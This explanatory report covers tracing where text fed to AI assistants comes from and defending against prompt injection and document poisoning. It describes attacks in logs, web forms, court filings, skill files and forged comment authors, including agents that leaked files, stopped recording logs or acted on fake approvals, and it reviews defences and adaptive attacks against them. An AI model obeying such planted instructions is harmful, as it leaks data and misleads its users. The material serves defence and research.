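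A signature is better evidence, because it shows that someone with a particular key approved the commit. Code-hosting services such as GitHub mark a commit as verified if the key belongs to a registered account. Malware on the programmer's laptop or a coding assistant may also be able to use the key. When someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key, so that signature is only as reliable as the website's sign-in.

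When an account pushes a commit (uploads it to the shared repository), the hosting service checks the account's credentials and records the push separately. The commit itself doesn't include that account. For an outside repository, the full record of pushes belongs to the hosting service and the repository's owner, and the investigator may be able to see only the public part.

Suppose a repository contains a setup file with a hostile comment aimed at coding assistants. The commit is unsigned and lists Priya as the author. The hosting service's record shows that a contractor's account pushed it at 02:14 with an access token. Priya may know nothing about it. The contractor may have passed on an outsider's contribution without reading it properly, or someone may have stolen the token. The investigator should look for an earlier copy of the commit in a contribution request, then ask the repository's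 owner what else the token was used for that night.

Sometimes no commit contains the text. François Deruty of the security company Sekoia warned in Clubic about code libraries that pick up a hidden prompt during the software build. The source code could be clean while the package that developers download is malicious, so the investigator needs to examine the package. She can build a copy from the source and compare the two, although some builds differ for harmless reasons.

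Harmful code can also come from an honest programmer using a genuine account. Barracuda gives the example of poisoned web documentation that could make a coding assistant add a password-leaking line to a program's sign-in code. The author, signature and push would all correctly identify the programmer who accepted the suggestion, but the hostile text would be on a web page that the assistant read.

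### Logs and web forms

Even a company's own logs contain text written by strangers. When someone visits a website, the server records the page they asked for and their User-Agent, and the visitor controls both. This text can mislead a model that a security team uses to summarise the logs. In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a researcher put an instruction in the User-Agent, and the model's summary gave a false IP address for the visit.

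He did the same with a failed login to a remote-access service, putting the instruction in the username. He then used a failed Windows logon. The documentation limited usernames to 20 characters, but Windows recorded 120 in the username field and another 120 in the domain field. The resulting summary wrongly placed the failed logon on a payroll computer, which could have sent an analyst to investigate the wrong machine. Microsoft decided that the long fields didn't need an immediate fix.

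None of these attempts needed a valid account. The company's server wrote each line of the log and nobody changed it afterwards, so an integrity check would pass. The raw line still had the true IP address, so an investigator who reads it directly can see both the address and the planted text. LevelBlue published single examples from three unnamed models, which show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

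There may already have been a real case. Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point told Clubic about a business whose AI agents read its security logs. Attackers put an instruction in the headers of their web requests, and the agents stopped recording activity from one address for ten minutes. A later hidden message had them start again. Merveille didn't name the business, and the account is second-hand. An investigator who suspects a similar attack can check the web server's own log for requests missing from the agents' records.

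Web forms have the same weakness, as the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce showed. When a visitor submits an enquiry form, the website saves the text in the customer database under its own account, so an employee who later looks at the entry may see a trusted system listed as its creator. To trace the entry, an investigator has to match it by time to the web server's log, which gives an IP address and a User-Agent. The visitor may have entered a false name, and a false email address too unless the company made them confirm it.

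### Court filings, where the filer is known

In Brazil, lawyers put a command in a petition telling the court's AI system to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. The system flagged and blocked the command. In Connecticut, a man representing himself in *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group* hid white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him and treat an earlier ruling as a mistake. He lost his right to file electronically. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) reports that the court said it didn't use AI to review filings.

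The Connecticut court could act without any of the tracing described above because it knew who had filed the documents and had power over him. A company that receives the same white text from an unknown sender has neither advantage.

Even so, the person who files a document may not have written all of it. Smith points out that a solicitor could pass on a client's document without knowing it contained hidden text. He also thinks the risk in ordinary evidence is easy to overstate, because most of it dates from before anyone expected a dispute, when the writers had no reason to include text aimed at the other side's software. A document created after the dispute began deserves a closer check.

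### The channels side by side

| Channel | Strongest evidence of origin | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A DMARC pass recorded by the company's own server, with the address of the server that connected | Who was using the mailbox, and why they sent the message |
| Calendar invitation | The same checks on the email that delivered it | Whether the named organiser sent it |
| Web page | The copy the assistant fetched, with its address and time | Who wrote the passage, especially if the site accepts posts or someone broke into it |
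| Link | The original message containing the link | Who composed the link, if the sender was only passing it on |
| Code | The hosting service's record of the push, together with a valid signature | Who controlled the account and key, and where the text first came from |
| Log entry | The raw line, with the IP address the server recorded | Who was using that address |
| Web form | The entry matched to the web server's log | Whether the name and email address are real |
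| Court filing | The court's record of who filed it | Whether the filer knew about the hidden text |

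## Checking origin and integrity before content is read

Tracing an email or a web page often ends at a provider that won't name its customer. A company has more control over the index its assistant searches, because it decides what goes in. Suppose Dana's company now puts a checkpoint between its shared folders and the index, where software, and sometimes a person, examines every document before it is added.

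### How signatures and attestations work

A hash shows whether a file has changed but not who approved it, since anyone can compute a hash. To make a digital signature, the signer's software signs the file's hash with a private key, as DKIM does for an email. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's holder approved that exact file.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, for example that the purchasing manager reviewed version 14 of the timber merchant's terms and approved it for the assistant. The statement includes the file's hash, so nobody can reuse it for a different file.

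A valid signature is useful only if the company knows whose key made it. An attacker can create a key in seconds, attach the merchant's name to it and sign anything. The company therefore has to get the merchant's public key through a channel the attacker can't alter, or rely on a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who owns a key. Many small suppliers don't sign their documents, but an employee can phone the supplier, confirm the contents and sign an attestation.

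### The checkpoint, step by step

1. **Identify the source.** The software records which account, supplier or web address the document came from and how it arrived. For an email, this includes the DMARC result. This step stops strangers and lookalike domains from adding documents automatically. It doesn't stop a thief using a real employee's account.

2. **Verify the signature or attestation.** This stops a forger who claims to be the merchant but doesn't have the merchant's key, and anyone who alters the document on its way.

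3. **Hash the approved version.** The software puts the hash in a manifest, a list of approved files that ordinary editors can't change. The remaining checks then apply to exactly this file, so an attacker can't swap in another one while a reviewer is reading.

4. **Compare what a person sees with what the model will read.** The software turns each page into an image, reads the words in the image and compares them with the text it extracts from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text were invisible on the page. This catches white lettering and tiny type. Some invisible text is harmless, such as image descriptions for blind readers, so a person has to look at the differences. The step misses any instruction in plain view.

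5. **Admit or quarantine.** A document that fails a check goes to a folder that the assistant can't search, and stays there until somebody decides. Without a quarantine, the assistant could read a suspicious document while a reviewer was still thinking about it.

6. **Check the hash again at retrieval.** If the file no longer matches the manifest, the software withholds it. This stops edits made after approval. The store holds passages as well as whole files, so the software needs a hash for each stored passage too.

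In the invented case, the attacker's version 15 would not have matched the approved hash, so Dana's assistant would have received version 14 or nothing. If the attacker had then submitted version 15 for approval, the comparison in step 4 would have exposed the white sentence.

If he had only replaced the account number, step 4 would have found nothing, because the false number is as visible as the true one. The company's protection would then depend on who could approve version 15. An attacker using the purchasing manager's session could approve it himself if she is allowed to approve her own edits.

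The checkpoint also interrupts legitimate work. When a colleague corrected the delivery address the next morning, it would have quarantined her version too. If a company required new approval for every corrected typo, employees would soon look for ways around the checkpoint. It makes more sense to reserve strict checks for documents that could lead to payments or changes in access, and to use lighter checks for meeting notes.

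### Why the check has to come before indexing

Some systems could skip the check at admission and filter at retrieval instead, withholding any passage whose source isn't on the manifest. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on official guidance to the UK building regulations.

LightRAG is an open-source system that stores a document collection both as passages and as a graph, a network of the things mentioned in the text with a short description of each thing and relationship. To test an attack on it, one researcher wrote 150 questions with definite answers, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and planted false passages to change those answers. With five passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150. He counted a success only if the answer gave the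 attacker's value, left out the correct one and wasn't a refusal. Readers would have had trouble noticing the attack, because accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points while the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3.

The manifest filter excluded everything not on the list, without judging the content. In the main configuration, it caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions, although a variant that handled the graph differently lost 32 points.

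To test the filter, he then left a genuine amendment off the manifest. The amendment's wording still reached the model in 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. LightRAG had already copied the wording into the graph's descriptions, which don't record which document they came from. The planted text had got through the same way. A filter that runs after indexing can therefore miss text already copied into the index. He recommends that organisations admit documents, including official amendments, only through an authenticated and logged process before indexing.

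The same experiment shows that a low attack rate can be misleading. Another layer of the defence checked each answer against the evidence it cited. Every configuration with this layer achieved its low rate by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and lost up to 74 points of accuracy on clean ones. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that a defence can even make a system give the attacker's answer to a question it had answered differently without the defence. Anyone buying such a defence should ask for its refusal rate and its accuracy on ordinary questions as well as its attack rate.

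### Poisoning as a supply-chain attack

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component that other people then install. An April 2026 paper on question-answering systems for US government agencies applies the idea to documents. It treats each document as a component that needs a verifiable origin before the system uses it. The design has five layers:

1. At ingestion, the system checks the document's hash and signature and looks for hidden text.
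2. At retrieval, it ranks passages by trust in their source as well as by relevance.
3. It compares each new document with the existing collection and flags policy reversals, claims that no other document supports, and figures that differ from the known ones.
4. It attaches the provenance of the sources to the answer.
5. It logs the path from each question to its answer.

The main test used 500 passages and 200 questions. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

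| Attacker | No defence | Origin check only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 13.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forger | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider with valid credentials | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Someone hiding text from human readers | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider who knows the defence and adds fake supporting documents | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 |

The origin check made no difference against either insider, because their documents carried genuine signatures. Only the comparison with other documents stopped them.

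In another test, the insider replaced 20 existing documents with copies that each had one number changed. This attack succeeded 17.5% of the time against the full system, because the comparison layer treats documents already in the collection as its baseline. The attacker in Dana's case also edited a document that the company already trusted. The paper proposes fixing the hash of each document at deployment and requiring a new attestation for every change. That should work as long as the insider can't issue the attestation alone.

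With 200 questions, a measured attack success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The comparison layer also scored zero against all five attackers when it ran alone, so the test doesn't show what signatures add to it. The paper concludes that its system did better against insiders than two rival methods, but in its results table one of them, RobustRAG, also scored zero against both insiders. The comparison layer also needs a collection with few false documents. When 5% of the documents were false from the start, 5.7% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% were false, 12.9% did.

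Many defences look for unusual documents by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a passage is about, but small changes to figures in the text can barely affect them. When a tax deduction was changed by $50,000, the original and altered passages had a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means identical. A swapped account number would presumably be just as hard to detect. A variant of the system therefore extracts the figures from each passage and compares them with a register of known values. It caught all 430 attacks that its developer generated from real tax documents, while embedding-based defences missed 79% to 90% of them. But it failed every time an attacker wrote the number in words, gave it as a percentage of another figure or shortened it to something like "$15.5K".

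### What the success rates of poisoning attacks mean

The April 2026 paper builds on PoisonedRAG, a 2025 study that He calls foundational. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker only has to write a few passages for each target question, worded so that the search ranks them highly and the model takes its answer from them. The attacker needs no access to the model or its standing instructions.

Success rates since then vary widely. Undefended systems gave the attacker's answer 8% to 13% of the time in the April 2026 paper, 22% in He's experiment and 79% in *TriShieldRAG* (2026). The experiments used different document collections, and research groups count refusals and partly correct answers differently. None of these figures predicts how often an attack would work on a particular company's documents.

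*TriShieldRAG* tests a defence with checks at ingestion, retrieval and generation. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1% against an attacker who hadn't adapted to it. The retrieval and generation checks recover the correct answer only while planted passages are a minority of those retrieved. If the attacker wrote three of the five passages retrieved, for example, the other two are outvoted. Admission control helps by limiting how many passages one source can add.

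Attackers who know the defence usually do better. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting such systems, reports that defences that seem to work routinely fail when tested against attackers who adapt to them.

### Tool descriptions and skill files

A company may approve a document once and rarely open it again, and it is even more likely to do this with a tool. A tool description is the text a model reads to learn what a tool does and when to call it. Under MCP, the server that offers the tool supplies this description, and the server's operator can rewrite it after the company approves the tool. A description that was harmless in March could contain a harmful instruction in April, with the tool's name unchanged.

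The company's software can hash each tool's description at approval and refuse to load one that has changed. But the hash covers only the description, so the operator can change what the tool does or what text it returns without changing the hash. The checkpoint therefore has to treat everything a tool returns as a new artifact.

Skill files carry the same risk. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, demonstrates an attack on Copilot Cowork, an agent that works with a user's Microsoft 365 files and messages. A user finds a skill online and uploads it. Five of its 81 lines are hostile, and each is about as long as the lines around it. When the user asks for a recap of the week's work, the agent loads the skill and follows the hidden instructions. It sends the user a Teams message containing images whose addresses include download links to the user's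 files. When the user opens the message, the attacker receives those links.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, however the user worded the request, as long as the agent loaded the skill. The same text also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, a more advanced model than some that Copilot's automatic setting uses. Five trials are too few to give a precise success rate, but enough to show that the attack didn't depend on luck.

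Copilot Cowork automatically loads skills from a folder in the user's OneDrive, and according to PromptArmor, administrators have limited oversight of them. The file in this demonstration was malicious before the user uploaded it, so checking for later changes would not have helped. Someone needed to read it first, which would not have taken long because it was only 81 lines. An attacker with access to the same OneDrive could also add five lines to an already reviewed skill. Checking a skill's hash each time the agent loads it would stop this attack, but the list of approved skills would need to be outside the user's folder.

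PromptArmor's suggested mitigations limit the damage but do nothing to the file itself. It recommends reducing what users can access and blocking downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites. Blocking downloads also stops people from opening files from those sites in Word or Excel, so many companies will be able to do it on only a few sites.

### What content credentials can establish for text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. C2PA calls each statement in the record an assertion. Software combines the assertions into a claim, signs the claim with the signer's credential and packages everything as a manifest. This manifest describes one file, unlike the list of approved files at the checkpoint.

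Photographs and videos have convenient places to store a manifest, but plain text doesn't. Version 2.4 of the standard has three methods for text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the page for a software library:

- In ordinary text, software encodes the manifest as invisible characters.
- In source code and other structured text, it goes in a comment or a block at the top of the file.
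- In a web page, it goes in the page's HTML code.

A company can also keep the manifests in a separate repository, which C2PA suggests for formats that don't support embedding.

The invisible characters survive copying and pasting between programs. Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another library, notes that the standard recommends them only where no other method is feasible. Unicode Consortium's *Embedded metadata in plain text* says the method breaks the rules for these characters, which are meant to select between variants of a visible character. It adds that EU regulators, who may not share engineers' assumptions, may expect even a plain text file to carry such metadata.

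Step 4 looks for text that a person can't see, which includes an invisible manifest. A filter that strips invisible characters to remove hidden instructions would destroy the credential too, so the software should verify the credential before cleaning the text. It also has to do this before indexing, because the signature covers the original text and won't match a passage cut from it.

If the manifest is valid and the company trusts the signer's credential, the company can conclude that the signer vouched for this text and that it hasn't changed since, but not that it is true or safe. The company can infer little from a missing credential, because most text has never had one and anyone can delete one.

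### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency published guidance with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) covers data used to train AI systems and data used to run them. These are its main recommendations for origin and integrity:

- Use authoritative sources where possible, and log the path that data takes through the system.
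- Keep the provenance records in a signed, append-only database, so that no single person can secretly rewrite them.
- Use hashes to detect changes in storage and transit.
- Sign the original data, and have whoever makes a later revision sign that revision.
- Before ingestion, check as far as possible that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material, keep suspicious data out, and sign the dataset when it goes in.
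- Consider requiring formal certification from outside suppliers that their data contains no known compromised material.

The advice on signatures is written mainly for training datasets, which change occasionally and have a team in charge of them. A shared folder may change hundreds of times a day, and most office programs don't ask for a signature when someone saves a file. A company can come close to following the advice by requiring a signed revision only when a document enters the assistant's store.

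Having the author sign each revision would help in Dana's case only if the manager's signing key were separate from her sign-in. If the company's software signs automatically for whoever is logged in, it would have signed the attacker's edit in her name. A key on a small device that she has to touch would have been much harder for the attacker to use from another computer.

The agencies refer readers to the security catalogue from NIST, the US standards body, for more general practice. The April 2026 paper maps its defences to that catalogue and places new attestations for edited documents under change control. A company that already follows the catalogue therefore has an obvious place to add the assistant's documents.

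*Data Provenance*, a guide page from the American research organisation RAND, recommends similar measures, including filters that let a system use only vetted documents. It also suggests scoring sources by signals such as citation counts and institutional affiliation. These scores may help with research papers, but a document such as a supplier's payment terms has no citations, and an account at a well-known institution can still be stolen.

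### Deciding which documents to scan

Companies often add a classifier that scans each document for hostile instructions. *ConfusedPilot* (2024), an early paper on attacks against company assistants, points out that even highly accurate detectors miss some attacks and that false alarms can interfere with ordinary use. The problem of false alarms grows quickly when hostile documents are rare.

In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 new documents, of which two are hostile. Its scanner catches 90% of hostile documents and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. The company has verified the source of 9,000 documents and could choose to scan only the other 1,000.

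| Documents scanned | Hostile documents from verified sources | False alarms | Expected catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | Any number | About 100 | 1.8 |
| The 1,000 unverified | None | About 10 | 1.8 |
| The 1,000 unverified | One | About 10 | 0.9 |
| The 1,000 unverified | Both | About 10 | 0 |

Scanning every document produces about 102 alarms, and fewer than two of them, roughly one in 57, are real. At five minutes each, checking them takes a reviewer more than eight hours, and by the fortieth the reviewer may be dismissing alarms without reading them. Scanning only the unverified documents reduces the checking to about an hour, and if both hostile documents are among them, about one alarm in seven is real.

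The saving assumes that hostile documents do not come through verified accounts. If one did, the smaller scan would miss it. Extending the scan to the 9,000 verified documents would give a 90% chance of catching it, but would also add about 90 false alarms and seven and a half hours of work. That extra work is justified for documents that could redirect a supplier's payments, but not for low-risk ones such as lunch menus. The company could reasonably scan every unverified document and any verified ones that contain bank details, passwords or instructions for agents.

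### When the source is genuine and the content is hostile

The main objection to these checks is that a genuine source, such as the dishonest clerk at the timber merchant, can supply hostile or false content.

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) studies attacks that contain no instructions. An agent looking for cheap flights might read on a website that the seller refunds 90% of the price after three days. If the agent believes this, it buys the ticket. A filter for hostile instructions wouldn't catch this, just as it wouldn't catch a swapped account number. Schlichtkrull argues that readers can't reliably tell true claims from false ones by their style, and that agents should check claims against other evidence, as professional fact-checkers do. An agent would choose which claims are worth checking, look for evidence, assess the source, decide what to believe and explain the decision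 to the user.

Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented cases about finance, healthcare, law, politics, charities and useless products. In each case, a model had to decide whether a misleading document belonged in a summary for a user. Without help, each model included between 61.7% and 98.3% of the misleading documents. Attacks involving fake charities succeeded most often, working nearly every time against every model.

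He then gave the models a sentence refuting the document, a critical background check on its source, or both.

| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

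The source warning helped more than the refutation for all 19 models, which is good evidence that information about origin is worth having. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a background check on a respectable timber merchant would find nothing wrong. That would leave only the refutation, and even when given a correct one, GPT-4.1 passed on 45% of the documents.

The experiment also supplied the refutations, which a real agent would have to find. Schlichtkrull reports that the best fact-checking systems correctly verify only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. If GPT-4.1 got a correct refutation that often and otherwise behaved as if it had no help, it would pass on very roughly 61% to 63% of the misleading documents. That share could be higher if a failed check wrongly endorsed the claim. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. All 60 cases were attacks,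 so the results don't show how often the same warnings would make a model reject accurate material.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Cordon-MAS* that models can detect a contradiction between two retrieved documents and still act on the false one. If the check finds a conflict over a bank account, the software should hold the payment without leaving the decision to the model.

### Corroboration and second-person review

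Public fact-checks can't confirm a supplier's bank details, so the company has to compare the new number with its own records or ask somebody. The comparison works when the person who sent the new number could not also have changed the company's records. In the invented case, the purchasing manager's account might also be able to edit the supplier list. An attacker with access to that account could then put the false number in both places, and the two would match.

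Alternatively, a second employee can approve the change from a separate account. Dana approved the false payment after seeing a finished table with the right names and amounts. The second employee should instead see the text the model will read, with the changes since the last approved version marked, and should phone the merchant on a number from an older record.

| Invented situation | Comparing with company records | Review by a second employee |
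|---|---|---|
| A thief changes the account number in the terms | Finds the conflict | Finds the change, and the merchant denies it |
| The thief changes the supplier list as well | Finds no conflict | Still sees a changed number and calls |
| A dishonest clerk at the merchant sends his own account number | Finds the conflict, but can't tell it from a real change of bank | Works only if the reviewer reaches someone other than the clerk |
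| The merchant really has changed banks | Raises a false alarm | Clears it with a call |
| A new supplier has no earlier record | Has nothing to compare | Depends entirely on the call |

Because people have time to review only a few documents, the company can use software to compare the records for every document and send conflicts and new suppliers to a second employee. It should also send that employee every edit to existing bank details, so that a thief who changes both records still triggers a review.

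Review by a second person can also fail. A reviewer who receives fifty requests a day may approve them by habit, and one who trusts the purchasing manager may skip the phone call. If the attacker has also stolen the reviewer's session, the log will list two separate approvals for the same fraud. In Barracuda's simulation, the finance team changed the bank details because the request came from the CEO's real account, and a second employee might well have approved it for the same reason.

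## Telling the model where each piece of text came from

A document that passes the checkpoint joins the user's request and the developer's instructions in the context. The software that builds the context has a record of where each piece came from and can pass it on as an origin label, a mark attached to text inside an AI system that records the text's source or the level of trust the system assigns to it.

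Dana's assistant might have left the bank details alone if it had been told that the white sentence came from a shared file and not from Dana. Developers have tried several ways to give models this information, starting with a line of ordinary text.

### A source line or delimiter

In the simplest method, the software puts a heading such as "text from an email" above the outside content, or encloses it in delimiters such as quotation marks or tags. The model itself is unchanged, so its answer depends on what it has already learned about headings and delimiters.

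The main weakness is that an attacker can write headings and quotation marks too. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports attacks of this kind, which researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and Largosoft described in July 2026. In one, a GitHub comment contained a forged author line, and coding assistants including Claude Code and Codex mistook it for a comment from a project maintainer. When the user asked for the maintainer's fix, the assistant proposed the attacker's command and ran it if the user approved. The approval step gave little protection because the assistant's explanation relied on the same forged author line.

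The forged punctuation didn't have to match the real punctuation. An ordinary program follows strict rules about where a field begins and ends, but a model estimates the boundaries, so even the wrong kind of quotation mark could make it treat the text after it as a new field.

### Marking every untrusted word

Spotlighting makes the boundary harder to forge by marking the outside text throughout. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) describes three forms. Delimiting marks only the beginning and end of the text. Marking puts an unusual character between all the words, so an email might reach the model as "please^find^the^invoice^attached". The developer instructs the model to treat any text in this form as data. Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as Base64, which only capable models can read reliably.

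The model stays the same and still produces an ordinary answer. In the 2024 tests on GPT models, spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. But those attacks were not designed to get around the marking.

For Gemini, Google tried a version that inserts a special token every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it worked mainly by breaking up the words of the planted instruction, which made the model less likely to recognise them as a command. The model could still summarise the email. The researchers expected the method to work less well against attacks in some languages.

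If the same is true of other versions, spotlighting's good results are weak evidence that models use information about where text came from, because the marking may just make commands harder for the model to read.

### A secret tag for the user's instructions

FATH, another method from 2024, labels the user's instructions instead of the outside text. It works in three steps:

1. The software creates a secret tag that an attacker can't predict and attaches it to the user's request.
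2. The model answers every instruction it finds, including any in the outside text, and labels each answer according to whether the instruction had the tag.
3. An ordinary program discards every answer except the one to the tagged instruction.

FATH doesn't retrain the model, and the user sees only the answer left after the last step. Its developers reported good results on Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, which are now old models.

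The tag is hard to guess, but the model still assigns each answer its label. It could also follow the hostile sentence while carrying out the user's task. If Dana's assistant did this while preparing her table, the false number would appear in the correctly labelled answer.

### Training on separate channels

Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions that appear in the data it processes. StruQ, short for structured queries, gives the model separate channels for instructions and data. The software marks the boundary between them with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't type a false boundary. Developers then train the model on examples with instructions planted in the data channel, where the correct answer ignores them, so that it responds only to the instruction channel.

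OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, also from 2024, uses more levels. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, and the user's rank above anything a tool returns. Some training examples contain conflicts between levels, and the correct answer in those follows the higher level. The model can follow a lower-level instruction that fits with the higher ones.

Both methods change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so the model no longer has to rely on a written warning. But a channel records only how the text arrived. If Dana pastes a supplier's email into her request, the email arrives as part of the user's message, with the user's authority. The company's payment terms and a stranger's web page may also have the same rank, because a tool returned both.

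### What adaptive attackers did to these defences

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences this way, including delimiters, written warnings and further training. The attack software had full access to the model and kept adjusting extra text around the planted instruction until the model was likely to start the attacker's action.

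The adaptive attack got past each of the eight defences more than half the time. On an agent that used the small model Vicuna-7B, further training had reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 56% to 12%, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. On Llama 3 8B, adaptive attacks worked far more often against the defended model than the 9% that ordinary attacks had managed with no defence.

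The test used 100 cases and two small models, and didn't include word marking, FATH or StruQ. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, tested twelve defences, including spotlighting and StruQ, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The low attack rates reported in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how well these methods work against an attacker who has studied them. A stranger who emails Dana's company may get only a few attempts, but they can practise beforehand on their own copy of the same product.

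### Building origin into the model

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, argue that the earlier methods fail because the model still decides whether to respect the boundary. Their Provenance-Aware Transformer, published in September 2026, changes the model's calculations instead. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models.)

The application gives every token a ring number before the model runs:

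| Ring | Source of the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's standing instructions |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user, and other content that the company chooses to trust |
| 3 | Untrusted outside content |

The ring depends on where the text came from, so the application doesn't have to judge the wording. The design then makes two changes to the model.

First, it adds the ring to the input. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the new design adds a second list that represents the token's ring:

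*input for token i = token numbers + α × ring numbers*

The model learns the scale α during training. Without it, later steps could make the ring's contribution too small to matter.

Second, it limits how much attention the model pays to untrusted text. To decide how much token *i* should draw on an earlier token *j*, a transformer computes a score from how well the two match. The new design adds a bias, B, that depends on their rings:

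*score(i, j) = match(i, j) + B(ring of i, ring of j)*

The bias starts as a large negative number when the model's own output or the user's text attends to ring 3, and as zero for every other pair. It has to cover the user's text too, because information from ring 3 could otherwise reach the model's output through that text.

Small changes in the score have large effects because the model converts scores into shares of attention exponentially. For example, if a trusted token and an untrusted one would each get 50% of the attention, adding a hypothetical bias of −5 to the untrusted token's score would reduce its share to about 0.7%.

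The training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, exam questions, mathematics and code to adapt the model to the new parts. The second uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain a planted instruction that the correct answer does not follow.

### How well it worked

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3 8B. SEP resembles the training data, while the other three sets are new to the model and involve classifying text or solving maths problems. SecAlign is an earlier method that trains a model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions.

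| Defence | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 21.3 | 24.1 | 17.2 |
| Delimiters | 11.7 | 9.0 | 22.4 | 4.1 |
| SecAlign | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Same training, without the ring parts | 0.8 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Provenance-Aware Transformer | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For this model, most of the reduction in successful attacks came from training, but the ring parts helped on unfamiliar attacks. They helped more on another model, Mistral 7B, where 17.8% of the PI-Attack cases succeeded after training alone and 0.03% succeeded with the ring parts. The DataSentinel result is less certain because its percentages match a set of only 58 attacks. The 8.6% is therefore five attacks, and zero out of 58 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

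The researchers also ran two adaptive attacks with full access to the model. These succeeded about half the time against the undefended model, 3.2% and 19.7% of the time against training alone, and 1.4% and 1.6% of the time against the new design. However an attacker rewords the text, the application still puts it in ring 3.

When the researchers switched off the attention bias after training, attacks on SEP succeeded 72% of the time, more than twice as often as against the original model. The ring numbers were still in the input, but they gave no protection by themselves. The test isn't quite fair, because the model had trained with the bias on and had little need to learn to ignore ring 3 text without it. Even so, the result suggests that the design works mainly by restricting what the model can read, and much less by telling it where the text came from.

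### What it costs

To measure the effect on ordinary performance, the researchers had another model compare the modified model's answers to 805 general requests with the original's. A score of 50% means it chose the two models' answers equally often, after correcting for length.

| Model | Training only | With the ring parts |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 57.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.1% | 48.8% |
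| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 42.7% |

Three of the four models performed about as well as their originals or better. Mistral did worse than its original, though the ring parts reversed some of the decline caused by training. For SmolLM2 and Llama, adding the ring parts cancelled the improvement that training alone would have brought. Leaving out the first stage of training lowered scores much more, with Llama's falling to 28.7%.

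Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that the design suppresses everything in ring 3, including legitimate content. This is probably its largest drawback, and these scores don't measure it. The 805 requests come from users, so they don't test whether the model can still use an outside document.

In the training data, the researchers put only the planted instruction in ring 3 and left the rest of the passage in ring 2. A real application usually couldn't identify which sentence the attacker wrote, and if it could, it could just delete that sentence.

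Dana's company would have to choose one ring for the whole terms document. In ring 3, the white sentence would have little effect, but the assistant would also struggle to read the merchant's payment terms. In ring 2, the assistant could read the terms, but the white sentence would also get through. Labelling each sentence by the account that wrote it wouldn't help either, because the attacker used the purchasing manager's account, which the company trusted.

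The researchers suggest using more rings, or reducing attention to partly trusted sources and checking them with a separate detector. Either change could make the design more practical, but the published results don't show how much protection would remain.

### When a document describes its own origin

Suppose the attacker also adds a line to the terms document stating that the finance director has approved the new account. The attacker wrote both this line and the false account number in the same file, but the model may treat the line as independent confirmation. Software has to supply the approval from a record the attacker can't edit, such as a signed attestation.

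Some agents act on fake approvals. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analysed 1,433 winning attacks from a competition that Lambda ran with UC Berkeley. One attack used a fake approval from a vice-president to get an expense claim past an agent. A similar approach made a supply agent increase an order fifty-fold. Since the analysis covers only winning attacks, it doesn't show how often agents reject fake approvals.

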